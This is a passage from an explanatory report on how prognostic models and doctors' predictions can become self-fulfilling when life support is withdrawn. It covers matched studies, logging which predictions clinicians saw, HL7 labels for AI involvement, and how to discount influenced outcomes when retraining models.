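All the good outcomes occurred in patients with fewer than two recorded signs. About 148 of the matched Korean patients and 94 of the matched Italian patients were in this group, so roughly 37% and 46% of them, respectively, recovered well. (The paper's abstract gives 18–26% for this group, but its results show that those figures cover all matched patients.) After weighting the Korean and Italian patients to resemble the full group of 497, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 17–18% of the 497 would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued.

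Only 60% of the patients had a Korean match and 33% an Italian one, and matches were especially scarce for those most likely to have treatment withdrawn. Korean doctors also did fewer of the guideline tests, typically two instead of four, so one unfavourable sign may not have meant the same thing in both groups. Doctors may also have withdrawn treatment because of something the score left out, such as another illness that was getting worse.

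#### Traumatic brain injury

The Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024) describes a study led by Mass General Brigham, which used data from 1,392 intensive care patients at 18 US trauma centres to model the likelihood that life support would be withdrawn. It was withdrawn from 90 of them, and 80 of those had a match. The researchers followed 56 matched patients for six months. By then 31 had died, and more than 30% of the survivors, or at least one in seven of the 56, had regained at least partial independence.

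*Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Healy, Edlow and Bodien, 2025) reports that the 90 patients were 59 years old on average, compared with 43 for the others, and that 44% had needed part of the skull removed to relieve pressure, compared with 14% of the others. Good matches for the patients with the worst injuries were therefore probably rare.

A matched study from Pittsburgh, published in January 2026, gives a higher figure. It covers more than 500 people with severe brain injuries at one hospital between 2002 and 2018. Troy (2026), in *Pitt study underscores chance for independence after severe brain injury*, reports that 38% of those who needed round-the-clock help at three months became partly independent within two years. UPMC (2026), the hospital system involved, announced that more than one in three patients could have become partly independent if their treatment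 had continued. But the 38% leaves out everyone who died in the first three months, so it would overstate the recovery rate for all patients who had treatment withdrawn.

The Pittsburgh results on timing are more useful for building a model. About 13% of patients moved from full dependence to partial independence between one and two years after the injury. A model trained on six-month outcomes would count those recoveries as failures even if no one had withdrawn treatment.

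### Patients who were dying anyway

Doctors often withdraw treatment from patients who, like the hypothetical Avery, would have died anyway. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, a study of 101 patients in eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and stayed on treatment for at least four weeks. A third had a good outcome after a year, but no patient with two or more unfavourable test results in the first 14 days did.

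Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who later did badly, and unlike those of patients who recovered. Most of the 39 would therefore probably not have recovered well even if treatment had continued. But the treating doctors knew the test results and could still stop treatment after four weeks, so Goetze and colleagues do not rule out that some poor outcomes were self-fulfilling.

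Lagebrant and colleagues' data suggest that the effect is small across a whole population of cardiac arrest patients. When they matched all eligible patients, not only those who had treatment withdrawn, 31–32% had a good outcome whether or not the study allowed withdrawal. This does not contradict their main result, because continued treatment might have produced about 88 more good outcomes among the 2,768 patients in the two trials (about 3 percentage points), and differences in care between countries could easily hide a gap of that size.

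Expert judgement provides a check that does not require matching. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 deaths at a Pittsburgh centre. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of the patients, and the other 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after less intensive care. Three or four experts separately estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

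In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the patient's chance of recovery at 1% or more. Because 1% is a low threshold, this does not mean that 64% of the patients would have recovered. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in only 16% of cases, and at 10% or more in only 18 of the 1,431 cases. The median estimate was below 1%.

These estimates may be too pessimistic. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had learned prognosis in a system where withdrawing life support tends to confirm a poor prognosis. They did recognise 30 patients who had recovered, whose cases Elmer and colleagues had included without revealing the outcome, but no one could check their estimates for the patients who died. From the data alone, the share of good outcomes at the centre could have been anywhere from 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, to 86%, if all of them could have.

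Healy and colleagues used simulations to show how much estimates of good outcomes depend on why treatment was withdrawn. They created 10,000 data sets, each with 500 brain injury patients, of whom 27.5% on average would have had a good outcome with treatment. They estimated that share in three ways: leaving out the patients who had treatment withdrawn, counting them all as poor outcomes, or giving extra weight to treated patients who resembled them.

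| Basis for withdrawal | Leave them out | Count as poor outcomes | Reweight treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Certain poor outcome | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
| Recorded characteristics | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Recorded and unrecorded characteristics | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

If doctors withdraw treatment only from patients who would have done badly anyway, counting every such death as a poor outcome is correct, and reweighting overestimates recovery by 7 points. If doctors base the decision on recorded characteristics, reweighting gives almost exactly the right answer. Healy and colleagues think the last row is closest to reality. Reweighting does well there too, but they gave the unrecorded characteristic no more influence than each recorded one. The error would be larger if doctors at the bedside see much more than the database contains. Matched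 studies have the same weakness, so their estimates of lost recoveries are more likely to be too high than too low.

### From doctors' prognoses to a model's predictions

Most of this evidence concerns human judgement, and even simple prognostic scores may have had little influence on some of the decisions. Witsch and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 77 German neurological intensive care units in which only 10% of neurologists routinely used the best-known score for brain haemorrhage.

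Withdrawing treatment should have the same effect whether a doctor or a model made the prognosis. Suppose a model led doctors to withdraw treatment from an extra 10% of cardiac arrest patients with fewer than two unfavourable signs. If 37% of those patients would otherwise have recovered well, as in the Korean matches, the share of good outcomes in the group would fall by 3.7 percentage points. Among patients with two or more signs, the share would not change, because none of them would have recovered well even with continued treatment.

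The human studies do not show how often a model would change doctors' minds, or about which patients. A model's predictions might lead doctors to withdraw treatment from patients for whom they would otherwise have waited. These patients probably have better chances than those who already have treatment withdrawn, and if so, the human studies would underestimate the harm. A model that is more accurate than the doctors could also prevent some mistaken withdrawals. Doctors sometimes withdraw treatment from patients for whom a model predicts a good outcome. Witsch and colleagues point out that this makes the model look worse than it is.

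To measure the whole effect, Witsch and colleagues recommend randomising hospitals instead of patients, so that only some hospitals use the model. If patients were randomised, a doctor who saw the model's predictions for half of them might apply what those predictions suggested to the rest.

None of these studies measured the effect for a deployed AI model. Wager and colleagues' pilot used artificial feedback, and the hospital studies concern withdrawal of treatment in general. Colacci and colleagues came closer with CHARTwatch, the warning system in Toronto, but they estimated its influence by reviewing alerts, without a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors received no alerts.

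## Sorting cases by whether the decision-maker had access to a prediction

A hospital needs a record of who could see which predictions in order to compare patients whose doctors had a prediction with those whose doctors did not, or to discount the outcomes that followed a prediction. It should record at least five levels of model involvement separately, because a yes-or-no field for "AI used" would hide large differences in how involved a model was in each decision.

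| Level of access | What to record | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use at the site | Dates when each unit switched the model on or off | Comparing whole units or periods |
| Prediction computed | Patient, time, model version and predicted risk | Finding patients with equal predictions whose doctors did and did not see them |
| Prediction displayed | Time, and the screen it appeared on | Sorting outcomes into influenced and uninfluenced |
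| Prediction opened | Who clicked on it, and when | Checking whether staff use the model |
| Prediction followed or overridden | The decision, its time and the reason for it | Studying how doctors respond |

Discounting should depend on whether the prediction was displayed to the decision-maker. If a prediction appears on the screen a doctor works from, the doctor counts as having had access even if they never looked at it, so some outcomes will count as influenced although the model had no effect on them. The advantage is that the sorting depends on how the hospital set up its software and not on what the doctor thought of the patient.

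That advantage disappears if the software shows only high predictions, as an alarm does, because the patients with a displayed prediction are then the sickest. A hospital can avoid this problem by storing every prediction, including those it does not show, and comparing patients whose alarms reached a doctor with patients who had equally high predictions before the alarms were turned on.

Doctors decide whether to open a prediction, probably according to how the patient is doing. In an invented example, a unit has 200 patients, and the predictions have no effect on any of them. Half are plainly dying and have a 5% chance of survival, and the other half are uncertain cases with a 35% chance. Doctors mostly want help with the uncertain cases, so they open the prediction for 80 of those and for 20 of the dying patients. Of the 100 patients whose predictions were opened, 29 survive. Of the other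 100, 11 survive. An analyst comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that the model had raised survival by 18 percentage points. A developer who trained the next model only on the unopened cases, taking them to be uninfluenced, would be using a group with 11% survival, although the rate for all 200 patients is 20%.

Whether the doctor followed the prediction is a worse basis for comparison still, since it depends directly on the doctor's opinion of the patient.

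Counting how often staff open a prediction can also miss many of the people who see it. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes scores that appeared both as a column in patient lists and in a summary report on each patient. Over three weeks in May and June 2020, the scores appeared in 1,122 lists, and staff opened 3,374 reports. Use of the lists seemed to be growing while report openings declined, possibly because the number of COVID-19 patients was falling. Each list counted once, however many patients were on it. This is adequate for measuring adoption, but sorting outcomes requires a record of which patients were on each list.

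### Logs and the timing of decisions

The main source for sorting cases is a prediction log, which the developer can build into the model. It should record every prediction with its time, the model version and the screens that showed it. Electronic record systems also keep access logs, often called audit logs. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that the systems collect these logs automatically and that the logs may offer insight into how users make decisions. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the logs could track primary care doctors opening and responding to inbox alerts.

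Anyone using an access log to sort cases has to work out which decision each click belongs to. *Emergency Physician Use of the Alberta Netcare Portal* used a time window, counting an access as part of an emergency visit if it came after the patient arrived, on the same or the next calendar day. This window is reasonable for measuring how much doctors use a record system but too loose for sorting decisions about life support, since a doctor may open the record after the decision, or even after the death. Whether a site has a system is also a poor guide to how heavily its doctors rely on it. In the same study, doctors at two Edmonton hospitals viewed about 53 and 27 screens per 90-minute observation, compared with 15 and 13 at two Calgary hospitals.

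Timing can also bias the sorting, because patients who die in their first hours may do so before the model has produced a prediction. If the hospital counts them as uninfluenced, they lower that group's survival rate. At the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 24 of the 200 uninfluenced patients survived, or 12%. Adding 40 patients who died before the model could run would lower the figure to 10%. The hospital can avoid this by starting follow-up at the same point for everyone, such as 24 hours after admission, and excluding earlier deaths from both groups. It should also exclude patients who were in the unit on the day it switched the display on or off.

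According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommended when the team published its simulations that health systems promptly start tracking the people whom predictions affect and that government agencies issue guidelines. Data from any patient whose care a model influenced may also be unsuitable for training other models, because nobody knows all the links between outcomes, such as the one between sepsis and death.

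Two models in use at the same time can also interfere with each other, because acting on one model's predictions makes the other's out of date. A hospital should therefore keep one log per patient, covering every model, instead of leaving each developer to log only its own product.

### Where uninfluenced cases come from

A hospital can use logs to sort its cases by whether the doctor saw a prediction. This doesn't work if every doctor saw a prediction for every patient, so the hospital also has to look for times and places where predictions weren't available.

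The obvious way to sort cases is by whether they came before or after the roll-out. *Monitoring for unintended consequences of EHR-based implementation strategies* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) did this to study an alert about helping cancer patients stop smoking. It compared staff activity in the record around 2,633 visits before four clinics introduced the alert with activity around 1,070 visits afterwards. A before-and-after comparison attributes to the model everything else that changed over the same period. This study ran from 2019 to 2020, for example, when the pandemic may also have changed the clinics' work. The cases from before the roll-out also get older every year.

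Hospitals without the system supply current cases, but their patients and practices differ from those of hospitals that use it. Practices can differ widely, since doctors in some countries hardly ever withdraw treatment after cardiac arrest. A developer who pooled cases from both groups of hospitals would measure local practice along with the model's effect.

Outages are an appealing source of cases decided without a prediction because a server usually fails for reasons unrelated to any patient, but they are short. If a model is down for 1% of the year in a unit that admits 1,000 patients a year, about ten patients arrive during the outages. For most patients already in the unit, doctors saw a prediction before the failure and still remember it. If the whole record system went down, care may also have changed for other reasons.

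A silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that clinicians don't see, is more useful. It cannot reveal a feedback loop, but it produces good training data because it records a prediction for each patient and an outcome that the prediction did not influence. Many hospitals will have such data from before the launch but may not think to keep it for retraining. They stop collecting it when the model goes live, unless they deliberately continue to withhold predictions for some patients.

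### A standard label for AI in health records

A hospital could in principle mark AI involvement in the patient's record itself. *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide to doing so from HL7, an international organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data. FHIR is HL7's format, in which each laboratory result, diagnosis or report is a separate "resource".

The guide has two parts, a label and a Provenance record. Software attaches the label, coded AIAST for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", to a resource to show that AI was involved. The label can also mark a single element, such as the conclusion of a diagnostic report, but it does not identify the AI or show how much it contributed. The Provenance record is a separate resource that points to the labelled one. It can list the AI system and its version, when it was used, the prompt and patient data it received, and any person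 who checked the result. HL7 requires the label but makes the Provenance record optional.

The current version, 1.0.0, is a standard for trial use, and HL7 marks the working draft as not an authorised publication. In August 2026, whether to require the label was still the biggest open question, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), which reported on a meeting with the guide's developers. HL7's change log now lists the requirement among the changes made since the ballot on an earlier draft. One developer at the August meeting had the guide working in two German practices with about ten doctors, where software turns dictation into suggested entries for the record and a doctor approves them. This tests the guide on documentation, which raises a different problem from showing a doctor a prognosis.

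HL7 lists model training among the reasons for labelling. A developer can filter out labelled data to avoid "uncontrolled feedback loops", which seems equivalent to discounting those data with a weight of 0. Whether this works depends on which data are labelled, and HL7 has changed its wording on that.

An early HL7 draft asked clinicians to distinguish between content inferred by AI, "decisions assisted by AI", and decisions made without AI. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a September blog post by a member of the project, described a similar spectrum, from data written by AI to data whose human author had some help from AI. The version that HL7 put to ballot covered data "created, updated, or otherwise influenced by AI". In the current draft, HL7 has replaced "influenced" in that sentence with "produced or manipulated".

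The shift is only partial. HL7's early draft already defined the guide's scope as the "production or manipulation" of health data, and its current rule still requires a label on every "AI-influenced" resource. The code's formal definition, which HL7 maintains separately, covers data "asserted by" an AI, including clinical decision support.

None of these wordings reliably covers the record that matters most for retraining. Suppose a model displays a 95% risk of death, and the doctors talk to the family and remove the ventilator. Staff then enter an order to withdraw treatment, a note of the conversation and a time of death. AI neither produced nor manipulated any of these entries. Under a broad reading of "influenced", the order might need a label, and perhaps the death too. But HL7 relies on the software that creates a resource to declare AI involvement, and detecting it is outside the guide's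 scope. The software that stores a time of death has no information about whether the doctors saw a prediction.

One of the guide's examples shows how a prediction can be left out of the record. An AI system analyses a patient's laboratory results before an appointment, and the doctor goes through the analysis with the patient. The doctor then writes a report with the AI's help. The report enters the record with a label, but the analysis is not kept because it is temporary. An audit trail could show that the analysis took place, but HL7 does not define one in this guide. If the doctor had read the analysis and then written the report without AI, the record might contain no sign that AI was used.

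Filtering on the label would therefore wrongly remove a laboratory result that AI had only copied from a PDF, which is harmless to a mortality model, and keep the death in the data. The label also does not identify the model, so a developer would need the optional Provenance record to tell one system from another. HL7 warns that a missing Provenance record does not mean AI was uninvolved.

The hospital has to link each outcome to its prediction log instead:

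1. Take the outcome from the patient's record, along with the time of any decision to limit treatment.
2. Search the log for predictions on display to the treating team before that time, from any model.
3. Mark the outcome as influenced, uninfluenced or unknown. It is unknown if the log has a gap, and a gap is not evidence that nobody saw a prediction.

A Provenance record can help with the second step if the prediction was saved as its own resource. It helps less when one AI system's output feeds another, as when a mortality model reads notes that a second system has summarised. According to Health Samurai, the developers accept that the guide does not cover such chains. The German practices handle them by saving the result of the dictation step separately, with its own label and Provenance record.

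### Patients treated despite a poor prediction

With a log, a developer can also try the second suggestion from Prince and colleagues, identifying patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. At the invented hospital, the 80 such patients had a 20% survival rate, which matched the correct rate only because all 1,000 patients were alike.

Now suppose the 800 patients with a displayed prediction differ in a way the database does not record. Of these patients, 200 show some hopeful sign at the bedside, such as turning towards a relative's voice, and would have a 50% chance of survival with treatment. The other 600 would have a 10% chance, so the average is still 20%. Doctors again continue treatment for 80 patients, but they now choose 60 with the hopeful sign and 20 without it.

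| | Patients | Survivors if treated | Survival if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors continued treatment | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Doctors withdrew treatment | 720 | 128 | 18% |
| All with a prediction displayed | 800 | 160 | 20% |

The treated patients' survival rate is 40%, double the true average and more than double the rate treatment would have achieved among the untreated patients. The only survivors in the database are the 32 in the top row, so nothing in it reveals the problem. A model trained on those 80 cases would overestimate survival, and some families would agree to weeks of intensive care because of its predictions. This error is less deadly than the self-fulfilling one, but it still misinforms families about what they want to know, the patient's chance of surviving with treatment.

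The opposite bias also exists, though it is probably weaker. Doctors who expect a patient to die may keep the ventilator running but decide against dialysis or resuscitation. The database would record that the patient was treated and died, even though the patient received only part of the treatment.

The record should include the reason for continuing treatment, because it greatly affects how typical the patients are likely to be. Prince and colleagues note that families often want to prolong a relative's life because of religious belief, guilt or unreasonable expectations, and that Canada does not let doctors withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment unilaterally. Patients who stay on treatment because a family or a legal rule required it are likely to be more typical than patients whom a doctor singled out as promising. They are not a random sample, since relatives also notice hopeful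 signs, but a developer who wanted to use overridden predictions would do better to start with these cases.

Prince and colleagues' two groups should also not be pooled. In the original example, 12% of the 200 patients without a prediction survived under ordinary practice, and 20% of the other 80 survived with treatment. Combining the groups gives 40 survivors out of 280, or 14.3%, which is neither the survival rate without the model nor the survival rate with treatment. The combined rate would also change with the number of predictions doctors happened to override.

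### Influence that no log records

A model can influence a doctor who has not seen its prediction for the current patient. Through King and Mertens's credibility loop, a doctor who has seen the model's predictions of death come true for dozens of patients with the same scan result will expect the same outcome in the next case, even when the model is down. The loop also affects patients whose predictions the hospital withholds, if their doctors also treat patients whose predictions they can see.

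A model's predictions can also influence decisions through guidelines. If a hospital analyses its outcomes, finds that no patients with a certain set of features survive, and writes a protocol advising against ECMO for such patients, the model's past predictions now shape decisions throughout the hospital. They may continue to do so after the model is retired. If other hospitals adopt the protocol, they are no longer a clean comparison, even if they never had the model.

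A doctor may also describe a patient to a chatbot on a phone, which leaves nothing in the hospital's logs. By a strict definition the outcome is still uninfluenced, since the doctor did not see a prediction from the model being retrained. Prince and colleagues refer more broadly to decisions made without access to "AI-based predictions" of any kind. The broader test is safer if the chatbot and the hospital's model are likely to give similar predictions, as they may if both learned from records or papers shaped by the same early withdrawals. But it is nearly impossible to apply with logs alone. The hospital would have to ask its doctors, and some would not remember or would not want to say.

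A hospital can at least watch for the effects. At the invented hospital, doctors without a prediction withdrew treatment from 40% of patients. If that share rose to 60% over a few years among patients with no prediction on display, survival in the supposedly uninfluenced group would fall from 12% to 8%. This trend would not prove that the model is responsible, because a change in the patients or in the doctors' general outlook could also produce it. Sorting cases by whether the site was using the model, rather than by whether a prediction was displayed, catches more of this influence because it treats all the site's later cases as influenced. However, it leaves almost no recent cases in the uninfluenced group.

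### What mislabelling costs

Suppose that 50 of the 200 cases labelled uninfluenced at the invented hospital were actually influenced, perhaps because doctors saw the prediction on a shared screen that the log did not cover. The 150 correctly labelled cases have 12% survival, which gives 18 survivors. The 50 mislabelled cases have the influenced group's 2% survival, which gives one more. Measured survival for all 200 cases is then 19 out of 200, or 9.5%, instead of 12%.

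If m is the share of the group that is mislabelled, the reading is

12% × (1 − m) + 2% × m

so every 10% of mislabelled cases lowers it by one percentage point. More data would not help. With 200 cases, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 2.3 points, roughly as much as the mislabelling does. With 20,000 cases, chance would move it by only 0.2 points, and the 2.5-point error would remain.

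Indirect influence usually does less damage per case. If the 50 doctors had only a general memory of the model's past predictions and withdrew treatment from 65% of their patients, halfway between the two groups' rates of 40% and 90%, 7% of their patients would survive. Survival in the group as a whole would be 10.75%.

A hospital that knows m can correct the error by subtracting the mislabelled cases' contribution and dividing by the share of cases labelled correctly: (9.5% − 0.25 × 2%) / 0.75 = 12%. To estimate m, it could check a random sample of cases marked as uninfluenced against the access logs and interview the doctors. If a review of 100 cases found 25 that were mislabelled, m could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, and the corrected survival rate from about 11% to 13%. The correction also assumes that the mislabelled cases were as strongly influenced as the rest. If their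 influence was weaker and indirect, the corrected rate would be too high.

Mistakes in the other direction do much less harm. If the hospital wrongly marked 50 of the 200 uninfluenced cases as influenced, and those 50 were typical, the estimate from the remaining 150 would still be 12%, with a margin of error about 15% wider. Cases of unknown status should therefore usually go into the influenced group, unless the patients are unusual. For example, patients who arrive from other hospitals with incomplete logs may be sicker than average, and leaving them out would make survival without the model look better than it is.

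## Choosing how much weight to give influenced outcomes

Training a model means finding the settings that give the smallest total error on past cases. Developers call the error on a single case its loss. It might be the squared difference between the predicted risk of death and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a death and 0 for survival. Ordinary training adds up these losses as they are. To discount influenced outcomes, a developer multiplies their losses by a weight w between 0 and 1 before adding them:

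total loss = losses on uninfluenced cases + w × losses on influenced cases

Most training software accepts a weight for each case, so this takes little programming. The difficulty lies in choosing w.

At the invented hospital all 1,000 patients are alike, so the model has only one number to estimate, and the total loss is smallest at the weighted survival rate. Of the 200 uninfluenced patients 24 survived, and of the 800 influenced ones 16 did:

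estimated survival = (24 + 16w) / (200 + 800w)

This gives 4% at w = 1, 7% at w = 0.25 and 12% at w = 0. Even at a weight of 0.25, the two groups count equally because the hospital has four times as many influenced cases as uninfluenced ones, so the estimate falls halfway between 2% and 12%. To get within one percentage point of 12%, the developer would need a weight of about 0.03.

A fixed weight also corrects the estimate less as influenced cases accumulate. Suppose the 200 uninfluenced cases all date from before the launch, and the hospital adds 800 influenced ones every year. At w = 0.25, the estimate falls from 7% after one year to 3.7% after five. A developer can prevent this by fixing the share of the total weight that influenced cases get and recalculating w at each retraining.

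Partial discounting does not work for patients who appear only among the influenced cases. Suppose the hospital begins admitting a new kind of patient after the launch, doctors see a prediction for each one, and 2% survive. A model flexible enough to estimate this group separately will predict 2% survival whether w is 1 or 0.01, because w multiplies both the number of survivors and the number of patients, and so cancels out. At w = 0, the model has no cases from the group and must extrapolate from other patients.

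### The power prior

The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen developed a Bayesian counterpart, the power prior, for borrowing from earlier studies that may not match the current one. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each of those values, to get an updated distribution called the posterior. The power prior raises the likelihood of the doubtful data to a power between 0 and 1. With influenced outcomes as the doubtful data, this gives

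posterior ∝ prior × (likelihood of uninfluenced data) × (likelihood of influenced data)^w

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplier, so w plays the same part here as in the weighted loss, provided the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

The Bayesian version also gives a range of plausible values, which shows the danger of an intermediate weight. With a flat prior and w = 0.25, the 95% range for survival at the invented hospital is about 5% to 10%, which excludes the correct 12%. At w = 0, the range is about 8% to 17%. A power prior with a weight of 0.25 treats 800 influenced cases as if they were 200 uninfluenced ones, so it narrows the range without correcting for how the influenced cases differ.

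### Setting the weight

The simplest policy is to fix the weight w before looking at any results, so that nobody can adjust it until the model looks good. It is also worth training the model at w = 0 and w = 1, because if the predictions barely differ, the choice of w hardly matters. It does matter at the invented hospital, where estimated survival differs threefold between those two values.

Another option is to choose the weight by testing on uninfluenced cases. The developer sets some of them aside, trains a model on everything else at each of several weights, and keeps the weight whose model best predicts the cases set aside. Repeating this with different cases set aside makes the choice depend less on luck. The test cases have to be uninfluenced because, if the developer tested on a sample of all 1,000 records, a prediction of 4% would have the lowest error, and the developer would choose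 no discount.

For a single group of patients, simple algebra gives the weight such a test should favour on average. Influenced cases reduce random error but pull the estimate towards the wrong value, and the expected squared error is smallest when

w = p(1 − p) / (n × b² + q(1 − q))

Here p is survival in the uninfluenced group, q is survival in the influenced group, b is the difference between them, and n is the number of influenced cases. At the invented hospital the best weight is 0.1056 / 8.02, or about 0.013, which nearly excludes the influenced cases. The best weight would be 0.26 if the predictions had lowered survival only from 12% to 10%, and 1 if they had made no difference.

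If n, the number of influenced cases, is ten times larger, the weight should be roughly a tenth as large, because random error averages out as data accumulate but the model's influence does not. A weight tuned at one hospital may therefore be far too high for a larger hospital with similar doctors and patients. The formula also needs a value for b, which is hard to estimate from a small uninfluenced group. With 200 uninfluenced cases, a developer could detect a gap of 10 points but could easily miss a gap of 2.

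Weights can also vary with how much access doctors had to the model's predictions. Some of the invented hospital's doctors saw no prediction but remembered earlier ones, and 7% of their 50 patients survived. The formula gives that group a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.013 for patients whose doctors had a prediction on the screen. A developer could give full weight to cases from before the launch, an intermediate weight to later cases whose doctors saw no prediction, and a weight at or near 0 to the rest.

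The levels should not depend on whether the doctor opened the prediction. In the earlier example, the predictions did not affect any of the 200 patients, and 20% survived, but doctors mostly opened the predictions of patients with better chances. If a developer gave the opened cases a weight of 0.25 and the others full weight, the estimated survival rate would fall from the correct 20% to (11 + 0.25 × 29) / 125, or 14.6%.

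A single weight for the whole model is probably also too crude, because influence varies between groups of patients and between outcomes. In Lagebrant and colleagues' matched study of cardiac arrest, patients with two or more unfavourable signs had no good recoveries even when treatment continued. A model that predicts good recovery could therefore give those patients' outcomes full weight with little loss of accuracy, but a model that predicts death could not.

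### Why no weight reaches 20%

For the invented hospital, the weighted formula gives survival estimates between 4% and 12%, depending on the weight. No weight raises the estimate to 20%, the survival rate with treatment, because the uninfluenced group includes 80 patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment on their own judgment, and those deaths count in full at every weight.

Prince and colleagues are therefore right that a weight of 0 might leave a model only as problematic as clinicians' own predictions. But an equally biased prognosis can do more harm when it comes from a model. A pessimistic doctor affects their own patients, whereas a model shows the unit's average pessimism to everyone, including doctors who would have kept treating. Prince and colleagues also note that wider use of AI makes its influence on outcomes more pervasive.

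### Discounting over repeated retraining

The estimates so far come from one round of retraining. To see what happens over many rounds, suppose the hospital keeps admitting the same mix of patients, shows doctors no prediction for one in five of them, and retrains the model each round on the latest 1,000 patients. When doctors see no prediction, they still withdraw treatment from 40% of patients, which gives an overall death rate of 88%. When they see a predicted death risk d, they withdraw treatment with probability d, as in the earlier self-fulfilling loop, so the patient's actual risk is 0.8 + 0.2d.

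Let s be the influenced cases' share of the total weight, which is 800w / (200 + 800w). The retrained model predicts the weighted average of the two groups:

new prediction = (1 − s) × 0.88 + s × (0.8 + 0.2d)

The predictions stop moving when the new one equals d. Substituting d on the left and solving gives

d = (0.88 − 0.08s) / (1 − 0.2s)

At w = 1, s is 0.8 and d is 0.816 / 0.84. At w = 0.25, s is 0.5 and d is 0.84 / 0.9.

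| Weight | Influenced share of total weight | Predicted mortality settles at | Actual mortality when doctors see the prediction | Survivors among 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 93.3% | 98.7% | 11 |
| 0 | 0% | 88% | 97.6% | 19 |

Discounting keeps the prediction from drifting towards 100%, and a weight of 0 keeps it at the correct figure for ordinary practice. But the last column shows that even with a weight of 0, only 19 of the 800 patients survive, compared with 96 under ordinary practice and 160 if doctors treated them all. This is because doctors who see a predicted risk of 88% withhold treatment from 88% of patients, when on their own they would have stopped treating 40%. Their pessimism affects the result twice, first through the training records and again when they act on the prediction. Real doctors may respond less strongly to the prediction.

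Discounting can also stabilize a loop that would otherwise never settle. The convergence result in *Performative Prediction* requires the data to respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and discounting scales that response down by the factor s. In the earlier cut-off example, doctors gave a preventive treatment only at a predicted risk of 40% or more, and the predictions alternated between 50% and 10%. Suppose one patient in five has no prediction and no preventive treatment. At w = 0.25, the predictions still alternate, now between 50% and 30%. At w = 0.08, they stay just above 40%, so every patient with a prediction gets the treatment and the alternation stops.

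### A score built only on fully treated patients

Medicine has an example of a weight of 0, although doctors' decisions, not a model's, shaped the discounted outcomes. *Severity assessment in maximally treated ICH patients* (Sembill, Gerner and colleagues, 2017) presented the max-ICH score for intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH), or bleeding in the brain. The researchers started with 583 patients at a German university hospital. They left out the 112 patients from whom doctors had withheld or withdrawn life-sustaining treatment within 24 hours, all of whom died, and built the score on the other 471.

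This exclusion depends on what the doctors decided, whereas Prince and colleagues' depends on what may have influenced the doctors. At the invented hospital, excluding patients by the doctors' decisions would leave the 200 whose treatment continued, of whom 40 survived. That gives the 20% survival rate that no weight on influenced outcomes could produce, but only because all the patients there are alike.

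The older ICH score, which assigns points for age, level of consciousness and features of the bleeding, overestimated deaths among the 471 patients. It predicted that 29% would die within three months, and 21% did. For the most severe tenth, it predicted that 97% would die, and 42% did. The 45% overestimate that Witsch and colleagues cite comes from a different calculation. Of the patients the older score flagged as likely to die, 67% died in the full group but only 37% died among the fully treated, a relative drop of 45%.

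Sembill and colleagues also found that the older score predicted which patients' care doctors would limit early (an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) better than it predicted death (0.80). Among fully treated patients, its AUC for death fell to 0.67. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because removing the sickest patients leaves a group that is harder to rank.

In predicting disability or death after a year, the new score had an AUC of 0.81 in the 471 patients, and the older one had 0.72. The advantage held up in other patients, which matters because a score usually looks good on the patients used to build it. *Multicenter Validation of the max-ICH Score in Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2021) covered 4,677 patients, 1,017 of whom had early limits on their care. Among the rest, the AUC was 0.81 against 0.74 in German hospitals and 0.85 against 0.78 at a US hospital.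 The new score also did better among all patients, with 0.84 against 0.80 in the German hospitals and 0.83 against 0.77 at the US one.

More recent results are less clear. *Comparative external validation of ICH prognostic scores for discharge outcomes* (de Souza, Neto and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores in 8,450 patients from 56 countries. The max-ICH score was better than the older score at predicting an unfavourable functional outcome at discharge, a category that includes death (0.81 against 0.77), but slightly worse at predicting death alone (0.81 against 0.82). A third score, ICH-FOS, which uses more inputs than either, did best on every outcome. The max-ICH score has more detailed inputs than the older one, including a finer scale of stroke severity and the use of blood thinners. Its advantage may therefore come as much from those inputs as from the exclusion, and none of these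 comparisons separates the two effects. A developer could separate them by fitting a model with the same inputs twice, with and without the excluded patients, and testing both versions on fully treated patients from another hospital.

#### Who is missing from the data

The main criticism of the max-ICH score is that the patients left out differed from those who remained. Their median score on the standard coma scale was 4, compared with 13 for the others, and their haemorrhages were more than three times as large on average. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* that studying only fully treated patients may make outcomes look too good. They advise against relying on the max-ICH score alone to predict poor functional outcome. They advise the same for the older score, partly because of self-fulfilling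 prophecies, so the guidelines give no reason to go back to it.

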